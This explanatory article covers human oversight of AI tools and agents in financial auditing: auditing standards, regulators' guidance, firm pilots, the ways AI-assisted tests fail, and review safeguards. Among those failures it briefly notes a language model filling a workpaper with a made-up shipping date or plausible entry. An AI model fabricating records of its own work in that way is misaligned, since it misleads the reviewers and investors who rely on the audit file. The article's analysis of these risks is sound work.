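# Human Oversight of AI in Financial Auditing, Compliance and Regulatory Enforcement

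## Audit, compliance and enforcement, and where AI is used in them

Human oversight of AI in finance means that people direct, authorise or check the work of AI systems that examine financial records. It arises in auditing, compliance and enforcement. In a financial statement audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are free of material misstatement, meaning error or fraud large enough to matter to the people who use them. In compliance, a company's own staff check that the company follows the rules it is subject to. A bank's compliance department, for example, screens customers' payments for signs of money laundering. In enforcement, a public authority investigates suspected breaches and can penalise whoever committed them.

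Auditors, compliance officers and public authorities answer to different parties and hold different powers. An external auditor is paid by the company but must stay independent of it, and can refuse a clean opinion but cannot fine anyone. A compliance officer is an employee who can hold up a payment or report a customer to the authorities. A public authority can demand documents and impose penalties on both companies and auditors. In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) does this for audit. In its July 2026 enforcement review, the FRC (2026) described problems it had found in companies' reporting and in firms' audits, and new procedures meant to resolve cases earlier. Many large companies also employ internal auditors, who test the company's controls and report to its board. They use many of the same techniques as external auditors but give no public opinion on the accounts.

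### One sale, from the ledger to the signed opinion

Suppose a manufacturer records a sale of £40,000 in its ledger, the running record of its transactions, on 29 December, two days before its financial year ends. The entry raises the year's revenue by £40,000 and shows that a customer owes the same amount. Management prepares the accounts from many thousands of such entries and is responsible for them. The auditor has to find out whether the accounts can be believed.

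*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on audit tasks, lists the stages of an audit in order as planning, risk assessment, fieldwork, conclusion and report. During planning, the auditor sets materiality, the size of error that could change the decisions of someone relying on the accounts. Suppose materiality for this manufacturer is £500,000. If the £40,000 sale is false, the accounts as a whole may still be fair. Thirteen false sales of that size would exceed £500,000, so auditors add up the errors they find instead of judging each one alone. A much smaller misstatement can also be material if it turns a loss into a profit or hides a fraud by senior managers.

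Auditors often look for problems in revenue, since managers under pressure to hit a target can bring sales forward or invent them. The auditor selects a sample of recorded sales, including the £40,000 one, and checks each against documents. The customer's order shows that somebody asked for the goods, the invoice shows what the company billed, and the shipping record shows when the goods left the warehouse. Even a genuine sale probably belongs in next year's accounts if the lorry left on 3 January. A receipt in the bank account, perhaps in February, shows that the customer paid. Working from the ledger back to the documents exposes sales that never happened. To find sales that the company made but did not record, which this test would miss, the auditor works from the shipping log to the ledger.

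These documents are audit evidence, the information an auditor uses to support the opinion, and some of them are more reliable than others. A dishonest sales manager can easily fake an order and an invoice, but a statement that the bank sends straight to the auditor is much harder to fake. Huang and colleagues built this distinction into their six synthetic audits, which average 179 files each, by putting records from the client in one folder and confirmations from banks, lenders and customers in another.

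In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies. Its general standard, *AS 1000* (2024), requires an auditor to obtain sufficient appropriate evidence, which means enough evidence that is relevant and reliable. The auditor must weigh this evidence with professional scepticism, which means questioning it and staying alert to error and fraud. A sceptical auditor does not assume that management is either honest or dishonest, and does not settle for evidence that is "less than persuasive".

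The auditor then writes up the test in a workpaper, which records the procedure, the evidence examined and the conclusion reached. For the £40,000 sale, this may be a single spreadsheet row with the order number, the shipping date, the amount received and anything unusual. A more senior colleague reviews the workpaper and sends it back if the evidence does not support the conclusion. At the end, the engagement partner, the named auditor responsible for the audit, decides whether the workpapers together support an opinion, and signs it. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence has to decline to give an opinion or withdraw.

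By signing, the auditor promises reasonable assurance, which the PCAOB defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance. The assurance is not absolute partly because auditors test only a sample of transactions, which may not include a false sale. Forgery, collusion and human error can also keep them from finding a misstatement.

AI tools are entering a process in which trained auditors already miss things. Regulators inspect a selection of finished audits, and the results give a rough idea of how often human auditors fall short. The most serious kind of PCAOB finding means that the firm signed without sufficient appropriate evidence, not that the accounts were wrong. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) describes a steady fall in such findings at the four largest firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), with a remarkable improvement between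 the 2024 and 2025 inspection cycles. International results are less favourable. Thomson Reuters' *Global audit regulators report slight rise in inspection findings in 2025 survey* says that inspectors had findings in 32% of the listed-company audits they examined at the largest international networks in 2023, and that regulators want to reduce this to 24% by the end of 2027. Inspectors often pick riskier audits, so the share across all audits is probably lower.

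### Language models, agents and the human in the loop

A large language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to interpret and generate text. An AI agent is a system built on one or more such models that carries out several steps towards a goal with some autonomy. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) distinguishes agents by their freedom to take these steps without instructions for each one.

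For the £40,000 sale, an auditor can give a language model the invoice and the shipping record and ask whether the dates and amounts agree. The auditor reads the model's answer before doing anything else. The auditor might instead give an agent the ledger and the whole folder of documents and ask it to test sixty sales. The agent then opens files, searches for the matching records, does the arithmetic and fills in the workpaper, and an early mistake can affect every later step.

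The FRC defines a human in the loop as a person who directs, authorises or reviews the system's actions or outputs while it is running. With a simple tool, that person prompts each action and reviews the result as appropriate. With an agent, the person may set the goal, supply information and step in only at control points, which are defined moments when the agent must stop for a human check or decision.

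### Where the tools sit along the path

Auditors now use language models at most stages between the planning meeting and the finished workpaper. Early in an audit, auditors read the minutes of the company's board meetings for signs of trouble, such as a dispute with a large customer. In a worked example from the FRC, the auditor still reads the minutes, but a tool also summarises each meeting, looks for themes across the year that no single meeting would reveal, and combines the summaries with the themes.

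A second example from the FRC is a tool that chooses which sales contracts to test. It splits each contract into numbered passages. A language model then extracts terms that may signal risk. Some are unambiguous, such as a refund clause or a very long contract, and others require judgement, such as whether the company has promised one thing or several separate ones. The model evaluates each judgemental item under a separate instruction. An ordinary calculation turns the results into a risk score, and every contract above a set threshold goes into the sample that the auditor tests. People designed the order of the steps and the model cannot change it, but it can refer a passage to a human when the criteria are hard to apply.

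In fieldwork, AI is most commonly used to match supporting documents with sampled transactions. A short summary of the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* lists this among current and potential uses, along with translation, arithmetic checks on the accounts, chatbots that answer audit teams' queries, and agents that automate certain procedures. *Auditors and AI in the New Era of Audit* (Barton, 2025), an article by a Deloitte partner, describes a tool that suggests how auditors can make their documentation clearer and more complete, which should make the later review easier.

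Barton also mentions analysing entire datasets instead of samples, which other firms emphasise too. Ingham (2026), in *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans in FTSE 250*, reports that Cath Burnet, head of audit at KPMG in the UK, compared it to stretching a net right across a river instead of dipping one in. Testing everything removes the risk that a false sale is missed because it fell outside the sample, but it doesn't help detect one backed by convincing forged papers. It can also produce a long list of mismatches that somebody has to follow up.

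Burnet was describing a pilot in which KPMG had AI agents audit a company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized London-listed companies, while its staff did the normal audit alongside. She said that the agents' work agreed with the staff's "in most cases". Kobie (2026), in *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*, drawing on the *Financial Times*, reports that there were 100 agents and that people told them what to do, supplied data from earlier audits, checked the work throughout and signed off the results. The pilot therefore compared an ordinary audit team with agents supervised by auditors, and it cannot show how the agents would have done alone. "Most cases" is also KPMG's description of its own experiment, given without an error rate. The pilot left Burnet more convinced that audits need human judgement.

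### How widely auditors use AI

The largest figures come from the audit firms. EY (2026) announced in April that it was building agents into the platform that 130,000 of its staff use on 160,000 audits, and that it expected them to support all audit activities by 2028. Those figures measure the platform's reach, not the number of audits on which an agent has done substantial work. Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to Test Advanced AI Agents in Next Phase for Audits* (2026) reported that KPMG said the same month it would try out agents that direct other agents, including on tests of revenue processes. *Deloitte Unveils Connected Agentic Intelligence in Deloitte Omnia to Advance Audit* (O'Bannon, 2026) described a single framework, announced in June, that connects Deloitte's new and existing audit agents.

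Regulators confirm that audit firms are using more AI but give no figures. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) says firms are adopting these tools "at pace", and its summary of the guidance adds that they are at varying stages. Canada's audit regulator, CPAB (2026), also notes increased use and additional risks for firms to address. The international forum of audit regulators, IFIAR (2026), published a report on technology in audits but cautions that it is not a comprehensive assessment across firms or countries.

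Surveys fill some of the gap, but their results depend heavily on what they count as use. In a 2026 webinar poll of 743 internal audit professionals by the research company Gartner (2026), 93% of audit leaders reported at least some use of AI, but only 30% of functions used it for audit testing. In a separate Gartner (2026) poll of 161 heads of internal audit in May, the share using AI was again 93%, and 60% lacked a formal AI strategy. For accounting firms, IT Brief New Zealand's *Audit firms embed AI while tightening validation controls* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 professionals, sponsored by the audit software vendor Caseware. In it, 66% said that AI was part of their firm's strategy, widespread in selected functions or at the pilot stage, which is a generous definition of use. Another vendor, DataSnipper, asked a narrower question in its *AI Report 2026* (2026) and found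 that 13% of some 200 professionals had integrated AI into real workflows, although 73% called it essential. The samples differ too much to combine, but it seems safe to conclude that most audit departments have tried AI and that far fewer rely on it to test transactions.

Audited companies are adopting AI too. KPMG's *AI in finance 2026* (2026) found that 93% of US companies expect to be deploying or scaling up AI in their finance departments within 18 months. Auditors' agents will then test some ledger entries made by the audited companies' own agents. Whether audits have improved so far is a matter of opinion. Half of the finance leaders in a survey covered by Bloomberg Law's *Finance Executives Set High Bar as Outside Auditors Turn to AI* (2026) thought AI had raised the quality of their latest audit, but those audits covered 2024 accounts and predated most of the agents described here.

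### Missed errors and false accusations

An AI system that examines records can pass something wrong or flag something right, and the two mistakes harm different people. If the £40,000 sale is one of many invented sales and nobody notices, the losses fall on those who trusted the accounts, whom the PCAOB lists as existing and potential shareholders, bondholders, lenders and other creditors. Most of them cannot check the ledger themselves. If the sale is genuine and the system marks it as fraudulent, the mistake harms the salesperson who booked it and the company, which must spend time and money clearing its name. A false flag in compliance may freeze a bank customer's account, and one in enforcement may expose a person or firm to an undeserved penalty.

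Auditing standards lean towards preventing missed misstatements rather than false alarms. The PCAOB defines audit risk as the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion when the accounts are materially misstated, so false alarms do not count towards it. An auditor who wrongly suspects a sale can usually ask for another document and drop the matter. An enforcement authority's false alarms are harder to undo, because an accusation can do damage before anyone has proved it.

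A person can guard against false accusations by checking each flagged item against the source document and hearing the other side before acting. The list is finite and the evidence is available. Missed errors are harder to find because the reviewer has to look where the system found nothing. In the FRC's contract example, a careful review of the selected contracts would never uncover a risky one that scored just below the threshold, so somebody would have to read a few of the contracts the tool did not select. For the board minutes, the tool cites a numbered passage for every statement in its summary, which makes an invented statement easy to catch, but an omission has no citation, so the auditor can find it only by reading the minutes.

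## Why auditing standards hold a person responsible

Most current auditing standards predate audit firms' use of language models. They place duties on firms and on named people, and leave them considerable freedom in choosing tools. An auditor deciding how much of an AI agent's work to check has to work out what ordinary words such as "supervise", "review" and "evidence" require when software has filled in the workpaper.

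### The international standards and their British versions

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board writes the standards that most countries outside the United States use, and the FRC issues British versions. ISA 220 covers quality in a single audit, and ISQM 1 covers quality across a firm.

Under ISA 220, the engagement partner takes overall responsibility for the quality of the audit, even when colleagues take on tasks. The partner must be involved throughout, closely enough to judge whether the team's significant judgements and conclusions are appropriate. The partner must review the documentation of significant matters and judgements, but does not have to read every workpaper. The standard's explanatory material lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, among the biases that can weaken an auditor's scepticism. This material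 dates from 2020, before generative AI reached audit teams.

ISQM 1 requires each firm to run a system of quality management, in which it sets quality objectives, identifies and responds to the risks of not meeting them, and monitors the results. One objective is to obtain and use appropriate technology. The chief executive, the managing partner or someone of similar rank has ultimate responsibility for the system. Someone therefore answers for the decision to let audit teams use an AI tool, and a partner answers for how an individual team used it. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) draws its guidance on AI tools from ISQM 1 and the documentation standard, ISA 230, and separates what belongs in each audit file from what a firm can document centrally. *FRC issues guidance on audit quality management systems* (Umesh, 2026) reports two new FRC papers on making such systems proportionate and effective.

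### The American standards

The US rules for audits of listed companies divide responsibility in a similar way. Under AS 1000, the PCAOB's general standard, the engagement partner must assign and supervise the work properly and determine that the evidence supports the significant judgements and conclusions behind the audit report.

The PCAOB's *AS 1201* describes supervision as explaining to team members what each test is for, directing them to raise significant problems, and reviewing their work. The reviewer evaluates whether the team member performed and documented the work, whether the procedure met its objective, and whether the results support the conclusion. The amount of supervision needed depends on the company, the task, the risk of material misstatement and the ability of each team member. A trainee testing late-December sales at a company that narrowly beat its revenue target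 needs closer supervision than an experienced colleague checking office rent.

The verbs in these standards have legal weight. Under the PCAOB's rules, "must" marks an unconditional duty, while "should" marks a duty that the auditor has to carry out unless he or she can show that something else achieved the same objective. Supervisors *should* review the work of team members, but the engagement partner *must* review enough documentation to determine that the team carried out the audit as planned, that its significant judgements were appropriate and that the evidence supports the report. A firm might therefore be able to replace some ordinary layers of review if it can show that the substitute works as well, but it cannot replace the partner's own review.

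The PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires the audit file to show that the work took place, who did it, who reviewed it and when. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to understand from the file what the team did, found and concluded. The firm must assemble the final file within 14 days of releasing its report and keep it for seven years.

The PCAOB adopted QC 1000, the American counterpart of ISQM 1, in 2024 and voted in September 2026 to ease its requirements (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has to approve PCAOB standards, approved the amendments on 2 November. The standard's start date, which became firm only recently, is 15 December 2026, according to Bramwell (2026) in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*.

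### Doing the work and answering for it

None of these standards requires a person to carry out every test by hand. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, on audit evidence, lists effective automation as one situation in which an auditor might test every item in an account instead of a sample. Software can match 20,000 sales with their shipping records without breaching these standards.

People have to do far fewer things themselves. The engagement partner must personally review enough of the file. Someone must exercise professional judgement, which AS 1000 describes as applying training, knowledge and experience to reach well-reasoned conclusions. The file must also identify "the person or persons who reviewed the work". AS 1215 is slightly looser about identifying who performed the work, though its drafters probably did not consider that a program might perform it.

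The engagement partner is responsible for the whole audit, including work by colleagues, specialists and other firms. An AI agent does not share that responsibility, because American and international standards both define the engagement team as people. The agent is a tool that a team member uses. If a trainee uses an agent to test sixty sales, the sensible reading is that the trainee performed the test and someone more senior has to review it. The trainee's own check of the agent's work does not count as that review.

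Regulators and professional bodies give five main reasons for insisting on qualified people, and some of them justify much more human checking than others.

### Somebody has to be open to sanction

When the FRC published its guidance on AI agents in March 2026, Mark Babington, its head of regulatory standards, said it is people, "the firms and responsible individuals", who are accountable for audit quality, according to Board Agenda. A responsible individual is someone authorised to sign audits in Britain. The FRC can fine that person or the firm, and the person can lose the right to sign, but the FRC cannot impose comparable penalties on a language model.

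Accountability is a hard argument to rebut for requiring a human signature, but an incomplete one for requiring human checking. A partner could let AI agents do the entire audit, sign without reading the file and pay a fine when the accounts prove false. The partner would have been held accountable, but the investors would still have lost their money. The prospect of a sanction protects investors only if it makes the partner check the audit before signing, which depends partly on how likely the partner thinks an inspector is to open the file.

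That likelihood may be falling. Board Agenda reports that the FRC will carry out fewer formal inspections and rely more on firms' own quality management systems. In the United States, the PCAOB proposed to rescind a requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Both moves have respectable reasons, including cost and better inspection results. But they would also make regulators more dependent on firms' internal systems, including how firms approve and monitor their AI tools.

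Sanctions can also fall on someone who had little control over the work. A partner who has two days to review the output of an agent that processed 20,000 sales may be liable for mistakes that nobody could have found in that time. Holding the partner accountable is fair only if the firm provides enough time and information to review the work, and the authority to stop the audit. These conditions also affect audit quality, because a partner who cannot influence the result has little reason to try.

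### Somebody has to weigh the evidence

AS 1105 addresses both the quantity and the quality of audit evidence. The auditor needs more evidence as the risk of misstatement rises, and less as the quality of the evidence improves. Collecting more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, so an AI agent does not strengthen the audit by matching every sale to forged paperwork.

A bank statement is less reliable when it reaches the auditor through the company instead of directly from the bank. When a company passes on an electronic document from an outside source, the auditor should find out how the company received and stored it, and test either the document for changes or the company's controls over handling it. An AI agent that opens a folder of PDFs may have no way to determine how the documents arrived or were handled unless someone supplies that information.

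Evidence can also conflict, as when the invoice for the £40,000 sale is dated 29 December but the lorry left on 3 January. The auditor should do whatever is needed to resolve the conflict and consider how it affects the rest of the audit. If the matter is significant, AS 1215 requires the auditor to keep the information that contradicts the final conclusion in the file. If an agent relies on the invoice and records only "date agreed", the reviewer cannot see from the record that the evidence conflicted.

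The evidence standard, AS 1105, also limits what an auditor can conclude from a tool's selections. When auditors pick items because they look risky, they cannot project the results onto the items they left out. Clean results on the contracts that a risk-scoring tool selects are therefore not evidence about the other contracts, and a person has to decide what further work those need.

This argument more strongly supports requiring a person to decide which sources to believe, and when to seek better ones, than requiring a person to read the documents. In the PCAOB's *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*, a speech from late 2025, a board member speaking personally cited AI-generated receipts so convincing that an executive at the expenses company SAP Concur tells customers, "Do not trust your eyes." Under AS 1105, auditors are not expected to be experts in authenticating documents. A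 confirmation straight from the bank is much more useful than a second look at a good forgery, and software can help to request and match one.

Auditors must also be able to explain how a tool reached its results. Svetlana Gadzhieva, an accountant writing for the California professional body CalCPA, reports that PCAOB inspectors have found AI-related failings concentrated in tests of journal entries, the individual postings that make up a ledger. Firms had used AI to detect unusual entries without documenting how they calibrated the algorithm, what data it used or how they evaluated its false alarms. Inspectors can treat missing documentation as a failing even if the tool was right. She also reports a PCAOB board member's worry that inspectors might ask firms to "turn over every rock" in a model's documentation, which would make an AI-assisted test harder to defend than a manual sample. Auditors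 might then keep a weaker method because it was easier to document.

### Scepticism as a duty of judgement

AS 1000 describes professional scepticism as an attitude that includes considering the auditor's own possible bias as well as management's. Those who want a human in charge argue that only a person can hold this attitude and that relying on AI may weaken it.

Senior American regulators have taken up the second point. In the speech, the board member asked whether auditors need a "human-in-the-lead" rather than just a human in the loop, and warned that AI could erode critical thinking. NYSSCPA's *PCAOB Officials Flag Opportunities and Risks as AI and Private Equity Expand* reports that George Botic, then acting chair of the PCAOB, raised the same concern in December 2025, but also credited AI with better risk assessment and more efficient testing of whole populations.

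The evidence behind the warning is rather indirect. The speech relied on research in which university students who used language models for writing and research put in less mental effort and reasoned less well than students who used traditional search. Unlike auditors, students have no client with a motive to deceive them and no licence to lose. Auditors might be more careful than students, or more rushed.

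If working with AI dulls scepticism, as this argument for human review assumes, then a person reviewing an agent's workpaper is a less reliable safeguard than the same person working alone. Adding a reviewer at the end may not restore that scepticism. It would help more for the auditor to form an expectation before seeing the agent's answer, for example by writing down which December sales look odd and why.

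Software may also do some sceptical work better than people. Looking for documents that contradict management's account is tedious, and an AI agent can keep doing it at any hour. KPMG said after its FTSE 250 pilot that AI asked "better questions" than auditors. But asking good questions is scepticism in the sense of AS 1000 only if someone also refuses to accept poor answers. When a finance director is pressing for a signature, refusing can mean delaying the report or losing the client. The case for a person is strongest where an auditor has to act on a doubt, and weaker for the search that raises it.

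### Competence to judge the work

AS 1000 requires an auditor to have the knowledge, skill and ability to do the assigned work, and to develop them through education, supervised experience and training. A reviewer who does not understand when a company may record revenue cannot tell whether an AI agent has applied the rule properly, however carefully they read. This argument explains better than the others why the human has to be qualified, because an unqualified clerk who clicks "approve" would formally meet the accountability requirement but add nothing to the audit.

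When an audit uses AI, however, the reviewer needs competence in the tools as well as in auditing. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which writes American standards for private-company audits, published a practice aid on AI in October 2026. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that, under the aid, engagement partners should understand the tools on their audits, confirm that the firm has approved them and make sure that staff use them correctly. The aid also suggests that a team may need a mix of audit knowledge, data skills and specialist support.

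Gadzhieva gives a useful minimum for this understanding, which is that auditors should know whether a tool performs exact calculations or produces probabilistic output. A program that adds up invoices gives the same total every time, and the auditor can recalculate it. A language model used to assess whether a contract contains one promise or several may be wrong even when its wording is confident. Few partners can examine such a model themselves, and the FRC accepts in its 2025 guidance that a firm that buys a tool may be unable to get some of the information it would have had if it had built the tool. In practice, the partner has to rely on the firm's specialists, as partners already rely on specialists to value complex assets.

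Firms may find it harder to supply competent reviewers in ten years, because trainees learn what a false sale looks like partly by testing hundreds of genuine ones, and agents are taking over that work. Botic said that firms and educators may have to rethink how junior auditors build basic skills. A firm that saves money by removing this work may need to spend some of the savings on other training, such as having trainees test a sample first and compare their results with the agent's.

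### Independence from the company

An auditor must be independent both in fact and in appearance. Under AS 1000, an auditor fails this test if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially. The test suits people and firms, which can own shares in a client, hope for a job there or depend on its fees. The firm that chooses, instructs and pays for a language model still earns its fee from the client, even though the model has none of these interests and one could argue that it is more independent than the people around it. AS 1000 does not address the possibility that the client's bookkeeping agent and the auditor's testing agent make the same mistake because they run on the same underlying model.

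The FRC has warned of a different risk, that an auditor may become less independent by telling a client what AI or other technological tools have revealed about its business. It published guidance on this on 16 November 2026. Wraight (2026), in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*, explains that the guidance adds no new requirements and does not ban AI. It applies existing ethical rules to insights that auditors give management or the board, and to tools that they let the company use to generate its own. According to Umesh (2026), in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*, the FRC wrote the guidance after auditors asked for help, and sees more risk where the work behind an insight was not part of the audit.

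The guidance identifies four threats. A tool that reads the manufacturer's whole sales ledger makes each of them easy to picture:

- The auditor uses the tool to recommend which customers the company should drop, and in effect takes part in running it. The FRC calls this a management threat.
- The company builds one of its controls around the tool's output, and next year the auditor has to test that control. This is a self-review threat.
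- The auditor shows off a proprietary tool that the company lacks, and it looks like a sales pitch for future work. This is a self-interest threat.
- The auditor regularly offers advice on matters unrelated to the accounts and begins to look too close to management. This is a familiarity threat.

Auditing standards already require auditors to tell the board about significant findings and weak controls, and this ordinary communication does not threaten the auditors' independence. The FRC also does not expect auditors to document a formal assessment of every insight.

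This makes a person responsible for deciding what the audit team sends to the client. It gives little support to the idea that a person must check each of the agent's tests, since a fully independent auditor can still sign off a wrong answer.

### Where the American regulators stand

In 2024, the PCAOB's staff published their first description of how firms were using generative AI, in a short paper known as a Spotlight. Firms then used it mainly for administrative documents, first drafts of memos and research into internal guidance. The staff wrote that supervisors should apply "the same level of diligence" to work done with generative AI as to any other work, as quoted by the accounting news site Going Concern. That was a reasonable starting point for memo drafts, but it is less helpful for agents that perform tests, because equal diligence may call for different checks. For example, a language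 model that has not found a shipping record can make up a plausible entry where a trainee would usually leave a blank.

The Spotlight also mentioned a research project on whether growing use of technology called for guidance, new standards or other action. So far the board has amended AS 1105 and AS 2301, the standard on responding to risk, to address what the PCAOB calls technology-assisted analysis, the use of technology-based tools to analyse electronic information. Gadzhieva notes that the amendments apply in full to audits of calendar year 2026 and require auditors to investigate the items this analysis identifies. They do not specifically cover AI or how firms govern their AI tools.

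In 2026, under its new chairman Demetrios Logothetis, the board asked for comments on its strategy for 2026 to 2030, including how to update its standards for AI. Gadzhieva describes AI and private equity as the two leading themes in recent responses, with large firms asking for clear, principles-based guidance. The board's chief auditor is also setting up a process for firms to raise novel questions about AI. In June, the board separately asked for public comment on its standard-setting for the first time. This led to revised agendas for standards, research and rules in the autumn, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *PCAOB Updates Agendas for Standard Setting, Research, Rulemaking*.

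Most firms currently work on the assumption that existing standards allow them to use AI if they validate it properly, but the PCAOB has not formally confirmed this. There is also no safe harbour, a set of steps that would protect a firm from penalty if it followed them. The AICPA's practice aid offers more practical help, and more guidance is to come on assessing risk and evidence when companies use AI. The AICPA takes the traditional view of responsibility. "Ultimately, the auditor remains responsible for the audit and the audit opinion," said Jennifer Burns, the institute's chief auditor.

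### Whether anybody has to check each output

A firm that wants to move quickly can read the same standards as support for lighter review. The standards are technology-neutral, and although they hold the partner responsible for the audit, supervisors have never had to redo every test a trainee performs. Under AS 1201, the amount of supervision depends on risk and ability, so a tool that makes fewer mistakes than a trainee should need less. Requiring someone to check all 20,000 matches would also remove most of the benefit of testing them. On this view, the standards establish who is responsible if something goes wrong, and the firm is best placed to decide how much checking is worthwhile because its money and reputation are at stake.

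Auditing standards do not require a person to check each output, but they do more than allocate liability. The partner has an unconditional duty to carry out their own review, which must be substantial enough to determine that the evidence supports the conclusions. A partner who looks only at a dashboard showing 20,000 green ticks has learned what the tool reported, but still needs some reason to believe it.

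The comparison with a trainee also favours the agent less than it first appears. Under AS 1201, every team member must bring significant concerns to a supervisor, and under AS 1215, a member who disagrees with a final conclusion should document the disagreement. Supervisors can review lightly partly because they expect a worried trainee to speak up. A firm can expect the same of an agent only if its designers have built in a reliable way for it to stop and ask, and the firm has tested that it works. A trainee's mistakes usually stay within a few audits, but an agent that misreads American dates as British ones can repeat the error on every audit that uses it. The firm's liability may become apparent only after many investors have relied on the results.

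Checking a small sample does not fully solve the problem either. Suppose an agent tests sixty sales and gets one wrong. A reviewer who picks ten at random and redoes them perfectly has a one in six chance of finding the error. That may be acceptable for small, routine sales, but it is much harder to defend for a handful of large sales in the last week of the year, and the reviewer would do better to check all of those.

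The standards therefore leave the amount of checking to the firm's judgement, but that judgement must be informed. A supervisor deciding how closely to review a trainee knows something about their training and past work. For an agent, the equivalent is evidence of how often it fails on similar tasks and whether it flags uncertainty in its output. Without that evidence, the firm has no good basis for claiming that its supervision matches the risk, and should review the agent's work as it would an untested recruit's.

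## How human checks are built into an AI-assisted audit

In its guidance of 30 March 2026, the FRC suggests how a firm can test an AI tool and decide how much of the tool's work to check. The FRC describes the guidance as the first from any audit regulator on generative and agentic AI. According to the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*, a working group that included eight audit firms developed the guidance, mainly for the central teams that build tools and write audit methods.

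The guidance adds no rules. The FRC says the guidance codifies good practice and is not a response to failings found in audits. But the FRC also calls it a foundation for its future work, so *Navigating Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), by the law firm Kingsley Napley, advises firms to compare their own practice with it.

### How an AI-assisted test can go wrong

The FRC describes three risks to audit quality. The tool's output may be deficient. A person may misuse sound output. The firm's methodology, its rules for how teams audit, may permit an approach that falls short of auditing standards even when the tool works and staff follow instructions.

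Deficient output from a language model takes five forms. In the audit of the manufacturer with the £40,000 sale, they might look like this:

| Fault | Example | Where a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (fabricated information) | The workpaper gives a shipping date for a sale that has no shipping record | In the cited document, which does not exist or has no such date |
| Omission (missing information) | A contract summary leaves out the customer's right to return the goods | Only in the full contract |
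| Distortion (misrepresented meaning or emphasis) | The directors argued at length about whether a large customer could pay, and the summary mentions "a routine credit matter" | In the cited minutes, if the reviewer reads for emphasis as well as facts |
| Faulty reasoning (an unsupported or illogical conclusion) | The tool puts the sale in this year because the invoice has a December date, although the lorry left in January | In the stated reasons, if the reviewer knows the revenue rules |
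| Inconsistency (unexplained contradiction) | The tool rates one refund clause as risky and an identical one as harmless | In a side-by-side comparison of similar items |

An agent can also go wrong between steps. In many agents, one model interprets the goal, plans the work and combines the results. Because that model can process only a limited amount of text at once, the agent may repeatedly compress its instructions, and the goal can drift. For example, an instruction to test whether sales belong in this year might become an instruction to check that each sale has an invoice. Small errors can grow as they pass between components. Two components can also interpret the same data differently, for example if one reports a figure in thousands of pounds and the other reads it as pounds.

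Auditors cause deficient output too. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor asks a tool to evaluate a company's controls one by one and then combine the results. The auditor doesn't ask it to look for weaknesses that several controls share, so the overall assessment may be too favourable. In another, the auditor uploads last year's memo as background, and its out-of-date facts about the company skew the result.

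The FRC gives an example of misuse involving a tool that finds and summarises the leases in a set of contracts. An auditor who mistakes the output for a summary of the whole contracts may never look for other obligations that belong in the accounts. More accurate output would not prevent this, because the tool has worked as intended.

The methodology risk arises because new tests are hard to compare with old ones. A tool can examine all 20,000 sales, but its result for each one may be less conclusive than an auditor's close test of a single sale. The FRC accepts that an AI-enabled test may be less persuasive than the one it replaces, as long as the firm does not overstate what the test proves and the audit as a whole still meets the standards.

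### Four defences and how they trade off

The FRC proposes addressing deficient output through system design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review and oversight. It suggests that every tool may need something from each, but it lets the firm decide the mix.

Designers can split a job into smaller steps, so that the model does not have to extract a contract term and judge its significance in the same step. They can require a citation for every statement and leave arithmetic to a calculator. They can also have a second model review the first one's work, preferably one with different weaknesses. A workflow that people fix in advance is usually less risky than one the agent plans itself, but it can fail when a step turns up something unexpected.

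Education covers when to use a tool, how to instruct it and where it tends to fail. Governance determines how much freedom staff have. A firm can make auditors choose from a library of tested prompts, which is safer, or let them write their own, which makes the tool more versatile. One of the many reasons the FRC lists for stricter rules is that reviewers may not reliably catch the tool's faults. This reason deserves more attention than its place in a long list suggests. If reviewers can't reliably catch the faults, adding another reviewer would do little good, and the firm would do better to narrow what the tool may do.

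A firm can rely less on one safeguard when another is strong. If a tool performs consistently well in testing and staff know how to use it, the firm can review its output less extensively. When auditors write their own prompts, central testing is a weaker guide to how the tool will behave on a particular audit, so they need to review its output more extensively.

In the FRC's board-minutes example, the imaginary firm can approve a summary tool that sometimes leaves things out because the auditor still reads the minutes. The firm would have tolerated fewer faults if the auditor relied on the summary alone. It thought a more complex system might make reading the minutes unnecessary, but doubted that current models would be consistent enough. The tool therefore saves little reading time. It is useful because it directs the auditor's attention and might reveal a theme that the auditor would have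 missed.

In this arrangement, each check may be weaker than the people relying on it believe. The testers accept omissions because they expect the auditor to read the minutes, but the auditor may skim them because the tool has passed its tests.

### Approving a tool, and approving it again

Certification is an audit firm's own process for approving a tool, not a licence from a regulator. The FRC treats approval as specific to how the tool is used, so a tool approved to summarise board minutes is not automatically approved to summarise leases.

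Certifiers can examine a tool's inputs, how its parts fit together and its outputs. If the tool uses a language model bought from another company, they usually cannot see the training data and may learn little about the model's internal logic, so they have to rely more on testing the output. The FRC recommends testing with ordinary cases, unusual cases, cases aimed at known weaknesses such as overconfidence, and a wide variety of other cases, because it is hard to predict where a model will do badly. The FRC sets no maximum error rate. The firm decides the number and severity of faults it can accept, based on how auditors will use and review the output.

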